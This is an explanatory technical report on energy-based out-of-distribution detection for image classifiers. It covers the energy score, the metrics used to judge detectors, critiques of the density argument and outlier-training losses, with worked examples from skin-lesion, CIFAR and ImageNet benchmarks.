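# Energy-based out-of-distribution detection and the choice of space for synthetic outliers

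## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it judged?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data, and for which the model's answers should therefore not be trusted. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). The term OOD detection dates from 2017, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), though older work on anomaly detection and open-set recognition has much the same aim. One of the survey's examples is a food classifier that should reject selfies uploaded by users. Without a detector, it will label them as some dish.

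One widely used kind of detector computes a single number, the energy score, from a classifier's raw outputs. The score is the negative log of the sum of the outputs' exponentials, and it is low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. It works better if the classifier also trains on examples it should accept (inliers) and examples it should reject (outliers). Real outliers are hard to collect because no one can list in advance everything a deployed system will meet, so researchers synthesize them, either as images or as points in the network's internal representation. *Know Your Space* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in medical-imaging experiments, this choice strongly affected which unfamiliar inputs the detector caught.

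### A classifier with a fixed list of answers

One experiment by Narayanaswamy and colleagues is a good running example. It uses ISIC2019, a public collection of 25,331 close-up photographs of skin lesions, sorted into eight diagnoses. They withheld three diagnoses (benign keratosis, vascular lesions and squamous cell carcinoma) and trained a classifier on the other five, which include melanoma and ordinary moles. They then ran the classifier on lesions of the withheld types and on 825 knee X-rays.

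None of the five labels is correct for either input, but the classifier still assigns one. Its five probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of melanoma raises the combined probability of the other four classes. It has no sixth option, and adding one would require training examples of "everything else".

The 2019 challenge built on the same collection showed what this does in practice. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. The test set of 8,238 images included lesion types absent from the training data, and the 64 teams knew that their algorithms had to put these in a ninth, "not trained" category. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* counts 2,047 such images. The best 25 algorithms put 11% of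 them in the correct category, about what random guessing among nine categories would give, and classified 47.1% as malignant. The most common wrong answer was basal cell carcinoma, probably because that cancer is pink and so are most scars and inflamed skin, Combalia and colleagues suggest. In a comparison with dermatologists, the algorithms averaged 6% correct on this task and the dermatologists 26%.

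Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because people normally measure it on images whose correct label is on the list. For instance, the evaluation in *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* drops the unknown images from that same test set and scores the remaining 6,191. A classifier can label known images accurately while a detector attached to it does poorly at picking out unknown ones. In Mubarka, Anirudh and colleagues' slides for *Know Your Space*, three medical classifiers have balanced accuracies of 95.9%, 99.3% and 96.2%, but an off-the-shelf detector attached to them scores 49.7, 75.4 and 53.9 on a scale where 50 is chance.

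However, according to *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), accuracy on known classes correlates strongly with success at spotting unknown ones across classifiers. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable hint about which of two models will be better at rejecting unknown inputs, but a hospital can't use it to judge whether the better model rejects them well enough.

### From pixels to a score

The skin-lesion classifier receives an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. A stack of layers called the feature extractor condenses these into a feature vector. The network used here is a standard design called ResNet-50, and its feature vector has 2,048 entries. The space of all such vectors is called the feature space, or latent space. Pixel space is the space of images as the network receives them.

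The last layer is linear. For each class k it holds a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k, and from the feature vector h it computes one number, the logit:

f_k = w_k · h + b_k

The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Logits of 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 82%, 11%, 4%, 1.5% and 1.5%. A resized knee X-ray goes through the same arithmetic, so it also gets a feature vector, five logits and probabilities that add up to one.

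A detector adds a score and a threshold to this pipeline. The score can come from the probabilities, the logits or the feature vector, and the threshold turns it into a decision to accept or flag the input. Papers differ on whether a high or a low score leads to a flag. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of detection methods, flags an input when its score is high, while Narayanaswamy and colleagues use the negative of the energy as the score and flag an input when it is low.

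An obvious score is the largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) first tested on a broad set of tasks in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but when a real digit was paired with noise, the digit got the higher confidence about nine times out of ten. A detector needs only this ordering, so the score can be useful even when it is badly misleading as a measure of confidence.

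*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) also gives a theoretical reason for caution. ReLU networks, built from the most common kind of unit, divide the input space into finitely many regions and behave linearly inside each. Moving far enough in almost any direction leads to a region that extends forever. There the logits grow at different rates, so the gap between the largest and the rest widens without limit and the top probability approaches 100%. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but it shows that distance from the training data doesn't guarantee low confidence.

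### Kinds of shift

Semantic shift and covariate shift can each make an input out-of-distribution. Semantic shift is the appearance of classes that were absent from training. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same, as when the same kinds of mole are photographed with another hospital's camera. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes. In the running example, the withheld lesion differs from the training data mainly along the semantic axis, while the knee X-ray differs greatly along both.

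Near-OOD data, such as the same kind of photograph showing an unseen disease, resemble the training data. Far-OOD data, such as the knee example, differ from the training data in both content and appearance. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between near and far, especially in medicine.

Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, so they propose one. A distribution is OOD if, for any percentage below 100, some region contains more than that percentage of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. This definition is strict. A slightly darker set of mole photographs would not qualify, because it would overlap with the originals. They therefore count covariate-shifted images of known classes as ID, since a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, a medical counterpart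 to that benchmark, disagree when it comes to medical images. Training data in their field are scarce and a classifier may well fail on images from a new scanner, so they want to test whether a detector would flag such images.

### Two measures, worked on ten images

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 99 images in 100 are familiar, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate. The usual measures compare the scores of ID and OOD images instead. Suppose a detector gives ten images these scores, with higher meaning more familiar:

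| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five lesions of trained types (ID) | 12, 10, 9, 7, 4 |
| Three lesions of withheld types (OOD) | 11, 5, 3 |
| Two knee X-rays (OOD) | 2, 1 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores as more familiar than a random OOD image. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. With five images of each kind, there are 25 pairs. The lesion with a score of 12 scores higher than all five OOD images, those at 10, 9 and 7 each score higher than four, and the one at 4 scores higher than three. The ID image therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, giving an AUROC of 80%. A perfect detector would get 100% and a random one 50%.

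Unlike AUROC, FPR95 depends on a threshold. It is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. With only five ID images, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, and the threshold has to drop to 4. The withheld lesions at 11 and 5 are then wrongly accepted, so FPR95 is two in five, or 40%. FPR95 depends heavily on the ID images that look least familiar. Raising the ID score of 4 to 6 would halve FPR95 to 20%, but would only move AUROC from 80% to 84%.

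FPR95 depends on which group is labeled "positive", whereas AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, does not. Someone who labels the OOD images positive and applies the name literally will set the threshold to catch 95% of them, then measure the fraction of ID images wrongly flagged. On the toy list, that gives 80% instead of 40%.

Neither number measures how often an alarm is correct, since that depends on how rare foreign images are. If 10 of 1,000 images are foreign, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% flags about 50 familiar images and 6 foreign ones, so roughly eight alarms in nine are false.

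Each kind of shift also needs to be evaluated separately. On the toy list, the AUROC is 67% for withheld lesions (10 of 15 pairs) and 100% for knees (10 of 10). If the two knees scored 13 and 8 instead of 2 and 1, their AUROC would drop to 30% and the lesion AUROC would stay at 67%. The pooled AUROC would be 52%, about what random scoring would give.

An AUROC below 50% is in one respect worse than chance, because the detector tends to rank foreign images as more familiar than real ones. On the skin-lesion task, Narayanaswamy and colleagues measured an AUROC of 75.04% on the withheld lesions for VOS (Virtual Outlier Synthesis, which trains on outliers made in feature space), but only 23.02% on knee X-rays. In about 77 of 100 pairings, then, the knee X-ray was scored as more familiar than the actual skin lesion. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on knees to about 77% but lower it on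 withheld lesions to about 25%, and whoever runs the detector doesn't know which kind of image will come next.

Gutbrod and colleagues traced one such reversal, in a classifier of surgical instruments, to unfamiliar instruments that lay close to the "grasper" class in feature space. The classifier's "grasper" predictions had an average confidence of 79% on familiar footage, but 94% on footage of robotic surgery on pigs, which shows other instruments. Any score that treats higher confidence as a sign of familiarity will rank such images the wrong way round. On the pig footage, methods that relied on logits or probabilities had an average AUROC of 33.71%.

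### Finished models, retrained models and the word "calibration"

Post-hoc methods compute a score from a finished classifier without changing it, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did with the softmax. This suits anyone who has already validated a model and doesn't want to alter it. Training-time methods change how the model learns, for instance by adding a penalty when an outlier scores as in-distribution. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, post-hoc methods generally did better than training-time methods among those that used no extra data.

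Energy-based detection often combines post-hoc scoring with training on inliers and outliers. The energy score is post-hoc because it needs only the logits, and the training changes those logits. Narayanaswamy and colleagues do both and call the training step calibration.

In machine learning, calibration more commonly means that a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the classifier should be right about 80% of the time on images to which it assigns 80% confidence. Calibration tests normally use only familiar images, so a skin-lesion classifier could pass perfectly and still label a knee as melanoma with 95% confidence. Hein and colleagues note that models useful for calibrating confidence on familiar inputs don't work for OOD detection. From here on, this report uses calibration as *Know Your Space* does, to mean training the detector with inliers and outliers so that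 a threshold on the score separates them.

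## How does the energy score tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones?

A classifier's logits tend to be larger for images like the ones it trained on. The softmax loses much of this information because it depends only on the differences between logits, but the energy score keeps it. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) proposed the score as a post-hoc replacement for the largest softmax probability.

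### From the Gibbs distribution to a score

In statistical physics, the Gibbs distribution turns energies into probabilities, and states with lower energy are more probable. Liu and colleagues apply it to pairs of an input x and a label y. If each pair has an energy E(x, y), the probability of label y for input x is

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / Σ_k exp(−E(x, k)/T)

Here T is the temperature, a positive number that controls how strongly the probabilities favour low energies. A softmax with a temperature has the same form:

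p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)/T) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

The two expressions match if E(x, y) = −f_y(x), so a high logit corresponds to a low energy. Physicists also define a free energy, which is −T times the log of the denominator. This gives one number for the whole input:

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

At T = 1, this is the energy score defined at the start. In the earlier softmax example, the logits were 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials add up to about 66.7, and the log of that is 4.20, so the energy is −4.20.

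The largest logit contributes most of the sum. At T = 1, the negative energy lies between the largest logit and that logit plus log K, where K is the number of classes. For five classes, log K is about 1.6. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) accordingly describes the negative energy as a smooth approximation of the largest logit.

Liu and colleagues, like Narayanaswamy and colleagues, plot and threshold the negative energy, −E(x), so that familiar images score higher. Some papers drop the minus sign from the definition of energy. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) defines energy as the log of the summed exponentials, so familiar images have high energy.

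The temperature T controls how much each logit contributes to the energy. As T approaches zero, the negative energy approaches the largest logit. As T grows, it approaches the average logit plus a constant, so the largest logit counts no more than any other. Liu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000 on a classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. FPR95 got worse as T rose, so they recommend T = 1, which removes the need to tune it. In contrast, *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport* reports that a large T widened the gap between ID and OOD energies for a network that had already trained on OOD data, so the best temperature evidently depends on how the network was trained.

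### What the softmax discards

Taking the log of the largest softmax probability at T = 1 gives a simple identity:

log max_y p(y | x) = f_max(x) − log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) = E(x) + f_max(x)

where f_max is the largest logit. In the example above, −4.20 + 4 = −0.20, which is the log of 82%. The softmax score is thus the energy with the largest logit added back, and adding it back cancels the overall level of the logits.

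Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits (10, 2, 1) and another (4, −4, −5). Each logit is 6 lower for the second image, so the softmax outputs are identical, with a top probability of 99.95%. The energies differ, at about −10.0 and −4.0. A threshold between these energies separates the two images, which no score based only on the softmax outputs can do.

Liu and colleagues show a similar pair of real images, one from CIFAR-10 and the other from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The classifier had trained only on CIFAR-10. Its top softmax probability is 1.00 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the SVHN image, while the negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11. By the identity, the largest logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1, so they account for nearly all of the difference in energy.

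The two scores also move in opposite directions when the other classes' logits rise towards the largest one: the softmax score falls and the negative energy rises. Write r for log Σ_k exp(f_k − f_max), which is close to zero when one class dominates and grows as other classes catch up. The log of the softmax score is −r, while the negative energy is f_max + r. An image that strongly resembles two known classes therefore looks suspicious by its softmax score but very familiar by its energy. For example, raising the second logit of the first image from 2 to 10 drops its top probability to 50% but raises its negative energy from 10.0 to 10.7.

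The better treatment seems to vary by network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares the two scores with the largest logit, which ignores r. Subtracting a term for the other logits, as the softmax does, suited a ResNet-50d, while adding one, as energy does, suited MobileNetV3. A Swin Transformer did best with the largest logit alone.

### Does energy measure how common an input is?

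Liu and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for energy. The Gibbs distribution can define a probability density over inputs as well as over labels:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z

At T = 1, the log density of an image x is log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Nobody can compute Z over all possible images, but it is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The negative energy is therefore "linearly aligned" with the log density, and an image with high energy is improbable. Liu and colleagues call the softmax score biased because it contains the largest logit as an extra term, which varies from image to image. Later papers, such as *ETran* (2023), repeat the argument.

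The algebra is correct, but it would work for almost any score. Exponentiating a score and dividing by the constant that makes the result integrate to 1 gives a density whose log is linear in the score. The density that a classifier defines in this way may not resemble the density of its training images, because classification training doesn't require it to.

Adding the same number c(x) to all the logits of an image x lowers its energy by c(x) but doesn't change the softmax probabilities or the cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers normally minimize. Here c can be any function of the image. For example, adding one vector v to every class's weight vector in the last layer raises each logit by v · h, where h is the feature vector. If v points towards the features of knee X-rays, a skin-lesion classifier will give knees low energy while making exactly the same predictions as before on every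 image. Both versions of the classifier have the same cross-entropy, so the starting weights, the optimizer and any penalty on large weights determine which one training produces.

This freedom was known before the energy score existed. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) points out that shifting an image's logits doesn't affect an ordinary classifier but changes log p(x), and uses this "extra degree of freedom" to train the logits to model the density as well as the labels. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes the same freedom in the softmax.

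Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a counterexample to the claim that the energy follows the log density of the inputs. Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. If each class's logit is minus half the squared distance to its centre, the logits give the correct class probabilities and their energy follows the log density. Expanding the square produces a term that is the same for every class. Dropping that term leaves logits that are linear in x, like those of a network's last layer. The class probabilities stay the same, but the energy changes and no longer follows the log density.

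In one dimension, with two classes centred at 2 and −2 and a variance of 1, the numbers come out as follows:

| Input x | Top probability | −E, squared-distance logits | −E, linear logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (between the classes) | 50% | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 (centre of a class) | 99.97% | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 (far outside both) | 100% | −32.0 | 18.0 |

The point at 10 is eight standard deviations from the nearest class centre. Its energy score correctly indicates a very unfamiliar input with squared-distance logits, but with linear logits it indicates an input far more familiar than the centre of a class, even though the two classifiers always assign the same labels.

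Yixuan Li co-wrote both this paper and the original energy paper. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) repeats the point, stating as a theorem that energy from unconstrained logits does not necessarily reflect the log-likelihood.

There is a partial reply. Training on cross-entropy pushes down the energy of ID data, a result that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits to Liu and colleagues. A short calculation shows how. If a small gradient step acts directly on the logits, it raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability p_k. The negative energy then changes in proportion to

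p_y(1 − p_y) − Σ_{k≠y} p_k²

This is never negative when the correct class is the most probable one. For the image with a top probability of 82%, it is about 0.149 − 0.014 if that answer is right, so the energy falls. Training therefore favours low energy on the images it uses, even though the loss doesn't depend on the level. But the calculation covers only those images, and the same change in the weights may lower the energy of a knee X-ray as much or more.

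Burapacheep and Li instead rule out arbitrary shifts by training a network whose feature vectors and class vectors all have length 1. If the features of each class then follow a particular bell-shaped distribution on the sphere, the log of the summed exponentials equals the log density of the features, up to a scale and a constant. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, this method cut the average far-OOD FPR95 from 38.39% with ordinary energy to 15.27%. It can't be added to a finished classifier, because the network has to be trained this way from the start. Training on outliers also fixes the energy level, by giving it explicit targets.

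### Is density even the right target?

A score perfectly aligned with ID density would not necessarily be the best detector. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved that ranking images by their true ID density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates ID images from uniform noise, which looks like television static. A classifier that can tell moles from static may not be able to tell them from knees, and they take this as a reason density works poorly on images.

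Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from similar mathematics. Density gives the best possible AUROC when OOD data are spread uniformly, but both that uniformity and the density itself depend on the space in which they are measured. Stretching an axis tenfold around one point cuts the density there to a tenth without changing any image, so a change of coordinates can reverse which of two images has the higher density. They therefore estimated density in feature space, using a diffusion model trained on a trained classifier's features. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 87.29%, about the same as the largest logit's 87.52%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it was 52.24%, compared with 82.90% for the largest logit. They suspect that their density model was too small for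 200 classes.

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), the energy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 91% on SVHN. The 2019 model, whose logits are trained to represent density, had 67% when that density was used as the score. One of the paper's NeurIPS referees asked how this could be, since the two scores have the same formula apart from a constant. The comparison isn't controlled, because the networks were different, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that energy works because it tracks density.

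The results for Morteza and Li's own replacement score support the same conclusion. The score fits Gaussians to a trained network's features and computes the energy from squared distances, as in the third column of the table above. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, it lowered FPR95 from 73.60% to 57.03%. On CIFAR-10 it raised FPR95 from 33.01% to 37.21%, although AUROC improved slightly. Energy is best thought of as a useful measure of how strongly an image activates the known classes, and how well it separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones has to be checked for each network.

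### The results of 2020

Liu and colleagues tested energy on six OOD collections with a WideResNet, a convolutional network common at the time. These figures, in percent, are for the finished classifier with no extra training:

| Trained on | Tested against | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | average of six | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |
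| CIFAR-10 | LSUN-Crop (scenes) | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | average of six | 80.41 | 73.60 | 75.53 | 79.56 |

The paper's headline result was an 18-percentage-point drop in FPR95 on CIFAR-10. AUROC rose by only one point, and it fell on Textures and SVHN. On those two datasets, energy did better than softmax at the lenient threshold that FPR95 uses and must have done worse at some stricter ones. Someone willing to reject more familiar images to catch more unfamiliar ones might have done better with softmax.

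Energy wasn't the best post-hoc score on every collection. On Textures, a detector based on the distance to each class's features had an AUROC of 97.33%, twelve points higher than energy. In *GOOD* (2025), which used a 100-class subset of ImageNet, distance in feature space also separated textures from ID images more clearly than energy did, but energy did better on three collections of plants, animals and scenes.

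### Changing the features before computing the energy

Several later methods keep the energy formula but alter what goes into it. ReAct caps unusually large entries of the feature vector, ASH sets many of the entries to zero, and SCALE rescales them. DICE instead drops some of the last layer's weights. These methods use the altered network only for detection, as *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (2024) explains for ASH and DICE, so the classifier's predictions don't have to change.

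Capping each feature's value can help the energy score separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Suppose a class's weights are all 1, a familiar image has the features (2, 2, 2, 2), and an unfamiliar one has (0, 0, 0, 8). Both get a logit of 8 for that class. With a cap of 3, the familiar image's logit stays at 8 and the unfamiliar image's drops to 3, which raises the unfamiliar image's energy. This works only if the large logits of unfamiliar images come from a few extreme features.

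In Burapacheep and Li's comparison on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, energy-based scores often seemed to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the softmax score. On far-OOD collections, average AUROC was 85.25% for the softmax, 88.72% for DICE, 89.92% for plain energy, 93.87% for ReAct and 94.54% for ASH. On NINCO, a near-OOD collection, plain energy did no better than the softmax (79.70% against 79.95%), but ASH reached 83.44%.

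### How plain energy ranks now

That ResNet-50 result doesn't carry over to every kind of network. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, compared 15 existing post-hoc detectors on four ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-50 and RegNet are convolutional networks, while ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers. The table gives AUROC in percent for five of the detectors, averaged over near- and far-OOD collections:

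| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 80.63 | 87.13 | 79.78 | 81.53 |
| Largest logit | 83.02 | 91.86 | 75.92 | 80.23 |
| Energy | 82.68 | 92.09 | 70.70 | 77.27 |
| ReAct | 85.52 | 83.62 | 77.48 | 81.93 |
| SCALE | 88.94 | 91.08 | 66.97 | 70.66 |

The energy score does better than the softmax score on both convolutional networks but worse on both transformers, by nine points on ViT-B/16. Part of that shortfall comes from the term r, since r is the only difference between energy and the largest logit. With 1,000 classes, r can add as much as 6.9 to the negative energy, enough to matter when many classes have similar logits. Averaged over the four networks, plain energy ranks tenth of the 15 detectors, behind the softmax score it was meant to replace. Changing the features can make performance depend even more on the network.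 SCALE was the best detector on ResNet-50 but among the weaker ones on the transformers, and ASH scored 52.38% on ViT-B/16, close to chance.

The way a network learns its classes can also change which score works better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) reports tests on a network that learned 200 bird species in successive batches. With five batches, energy had an AUROC of 83.75% and the softmax score 79.30%. With 20 batches, energy dropped to 73.42%, while the softmax score was nearly unchanged at 79.56%.

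Some failures affect every score computed from logits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives the example of a classifier, trained on trucks but not dogs, whose predictions are about equally uncertain for both. Neither energy nor the softmax can separate two groups of images whose logits are similar.

Of these tests, the closest to the skin-lesion example is in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026). Shah fine-tuned a small ResNet-18 to sort apple leaves into healthy ones and four diseases, then tested it on pictures of cars, textures and flowers. Energy had AUROCs of 51.6%, 77.7% and 40.4%, and the softmax had 48.2%, 77.5% and 41.5%. Energy therefore gained 3.4 points on cars and 0.2 on textures but lost 1.1 on flowers, which is little for what Shah calls a meaningful improvement. It barely beat chance on cars, and it tended to rank flowers as more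 familiar than the apple leaves. Both scores also had an FPR95 above 94% on all three collections. Replacing the softmax with energy helped this network very little, but after Shah fine-tuned it on outliers, energy's AUROC on flowers rose to 95.2%.

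## How does training on inliers and outliers reshape the energy?

Training on inliers and outliers sets one energy target for images the classifier should accept and another for images it should reject. Because cross-entropy does not constrain the overall level of a classifier's energies, a flexible enough network can meet both targets without changing any predictions.

### The three-part objective

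In simplified notation, Narayanaswamy and colleagues minimize

L = L_CE + α · L_in + β · L_out

L_CE is the cross-entropy on labelled training images. L_in grows when inliers have high energy, and L_out grows when outliers have low energy. The outliers need no class labels because L_out depends only on their energy. The weights α and β are both 0.1. Liu and colleagues had earlier used the same objective with a single weight of 0.1 and the training images as inliers. Narayanaswamy and colleagues instead synthesize the inliers in feature space.

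Both groups use squared hinge losses for the two energy terms:

L_in = average over inliers of max(0, E(x) − m_in)²

L_out = average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))²

The margins m_in and m_out are the two targets. An inlier costs nothing once its energy is at or below m_in, and an outlier costs nothing once its energy is at or above m_out. With margins of −23 and −5, the penalties are as follows:

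| Energy | Penalty for an inlier | Penalty for an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| −25 | 0 | 400 |
| −20 | 9 | 225 |
| −12 | 121 | 49 |
| −3 | 400 | 0 |

An image with an energy of −12 adds to the loss whether it is an inlier or an outlier, so training tends to move energies out of the region between the margins. The penalty is squared, so its gradient with respect to the energy is largest for images furthest on the wrong side of their margin.

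The inlier target is demanding. With ten classes, an energy of −23 requires a largest logit of at least 20.7, while an outlier at −5 can have no logit above 5. Before this training, the CIFAR-10 photograph in the previous section had an energy of −11.19, which would give a loss of about 139. The house number, at −7.11, would give a loss of only about 4.5 as an outlier. Training on this pair would therefore at first mainly lower the photograph's energy.

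A small increase in logit k lowers the energy in proportion to p_k, the softmax probability of class k. The inlier term therefore raises each logit in proportion to its class probability, and the outlier term lowers each logit in the same proportion. If the classifier is confident about an image, both terms change almost only the top logit.

### Choosing the margins

The margins in Liu and colleagues' paper are best taken from Appendix B, because the main text swaps the candidates for m_in and m_out. It lists −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for m_out. The appendix gives the best m_in as −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, and the best m_out as −5 for both. If m_in were −5 and m_out were −23, energies between the two would not be penalized for either group, so the network could leave inliers and outliers mixed together in that range.

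Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin, which only requires each outlier's energy to exceed an inlier's by a set amount. The difference between inlier and outlier energies became stable, but the energies themselves kept drifting. This makes sense because shifting every energy by the same amount doesn't change a loss that depends only on differences. Training was more stable with two separate margins.

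Margins don't transfer well between networks. In Shah's apple-leaf experiment, one leaf had an energy of −9.4 after fine-tuning and one flower had −1.4. These energies are clearly separated, but an inlier margin of −23 would still give the leaf a penalty of 185. Shah instead set the inlier and outlier margins at the median energies that the untuned classifier gave to validation images of each group. This works only if the untuned classifier already gives inliers lower energy than outliers. It tended to give flowers lower energy than leaves, so if flowers had been the training outliers, the outlier margin would probably have been below the inlier margin.

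Choosing margins by detection performance also requires some outliers to validate on. Liu and colleagues had such outliers and picked the margins with the lowest FPR95. Narayanaswamy and colleagues assumed no access to the test outliers, so they chose their margins of −20 and −7, along with their other settings, by classification accuracy on validation images. Accuracy depends so little on the energy level that it is a weak guide to the margins.

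### What each term does alone

If the objective had only the cross-entropy and the inlier term, the network could satisfy both by adding 12 to the constant b_k of every class in its last layer. A skin lesion with energy −11 would move to −23, as the inlier term requires, but a knee X-ray with energy −7 would also move, to −19. Every prediction and the ranking of lesions and knees would stay the same, so the detector would separate them no better than before. The outlier term prevents this, because an outlier with energy −19 adds 196 to the loss.

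Real training changes the weights less evenly than this, and it can lower the energy of foreign images more than that of familiar ones. Narayanaswamy and colleagues call this over-generalization. On the skin-lesion data, training with inliers alone gave an average AUROC of 71.3% when the inliers were images and 72.2% when they were points in feature space. Combining feature-space inliers with image outliers gave 91.8%. This shows that inliers alone aren't enough, but the comparison doesn't include a classifier trained without inliers or outliers, so we can't tell whether the inliers helped at all.

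The outlier term has the opposite shortcut, which is to subtract the same amount from every b_k. This raises all energies, including those of valid lesions. The shift is harmless if it is even and the operator resets the threshold, but if it is uneven, the detector rejects the valid images that look most like the outliers. Setting the threshold to accept 95% of ID images limits these rejections, but the threshold must then be lower, which lets more foreign images through.

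Shah found that outliers can influence training too strongly. With a high learning rate and a heavy weight on the outliers, one classifier drifted towards uniform predictions on valid leaves. In a related method that trains on an unlabelled mixture of familiar and foreign images, validation accuracy dropped by 20% and the energies of valid leaves rose from −8 towards 0. Lower learning rates fixed the first problem, and the second also needed a cap on one of the loss weights.

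There may be a subtler problem with valid images of poor quality. *The Best of Both Worlds* reports that the classification accuracy of leading detection methods often collapses when an image contains even slight noise. This finding concerns labels rather than rejections, but both would matter to a hospital with a noisy scanner. Training on inliers that cover harmless variation may help, provided the outliers stop the low-energy region from spreading too far.

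### A logistic loss instead of margins

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, replaced the two hinges with a logistic loss. A small network φ takes the energy and returns a number, and the loss is

L = average over outliers of log(1 + exp(−φ(E))) + average over inliers of log(1 + exp(φ(E)))

The outliers here are points sampled in feature space. If φ(E) is 2, the logistic loss is about 0.13 for an outlier and about 2.13 for an inlier. The loss grows roughly linearly for large errors, so an inlier at φ(E) = 10 has a loss of about 10, whereas a squared hinge gives 100 for an energy ten units past its margin. The logistic loss also never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing the two groups apart.

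The detector's score, 1/(1 + exp(φ(E))), estimates the probability that the input is ID. The formula does not force φ to increase with energy. If φ decreased with energy, the loss could be small even when outliers had low energy, so it is safer to threshold this score, as Du and colleagues do, than the raw energy.

The loss comes from a simpler one that counts errors. The stated aim is for ID data to have negative energy and outliers positive energy, but the printed formula adds 1 for each outlier with energy above zero and 1 for each ID input with energy at or below zero. This penalizes the intended result, so the inequality signs appear to be reversed. The logistic loss that follows favors the intended signs, and *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) restates it with a target of 1 for ID samples and 0 for outliers.

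Du and colleagues compared the losses on object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. One detector trained on BDD-100k, a set of driving scenes, and the other on PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday objects. The OOD images came from MS-COCO, another photograph collection. VOS also learns a weight for each class inside the energy formula, so one variant keeps those weights fixed. These are the FPR95 figures, in percent:

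| Training on outliers | BDD-100k | PASCAL-VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Squared hinge loss | 54.29 | 49.75 |
| Logistic loss, fixed class weights | 49.25 | 51.59 |
| Logistic loss, learned class weights (VOS) | 44.27 | 47.53 |
| Outliers as an extra class | 52.98 | 65.25 |

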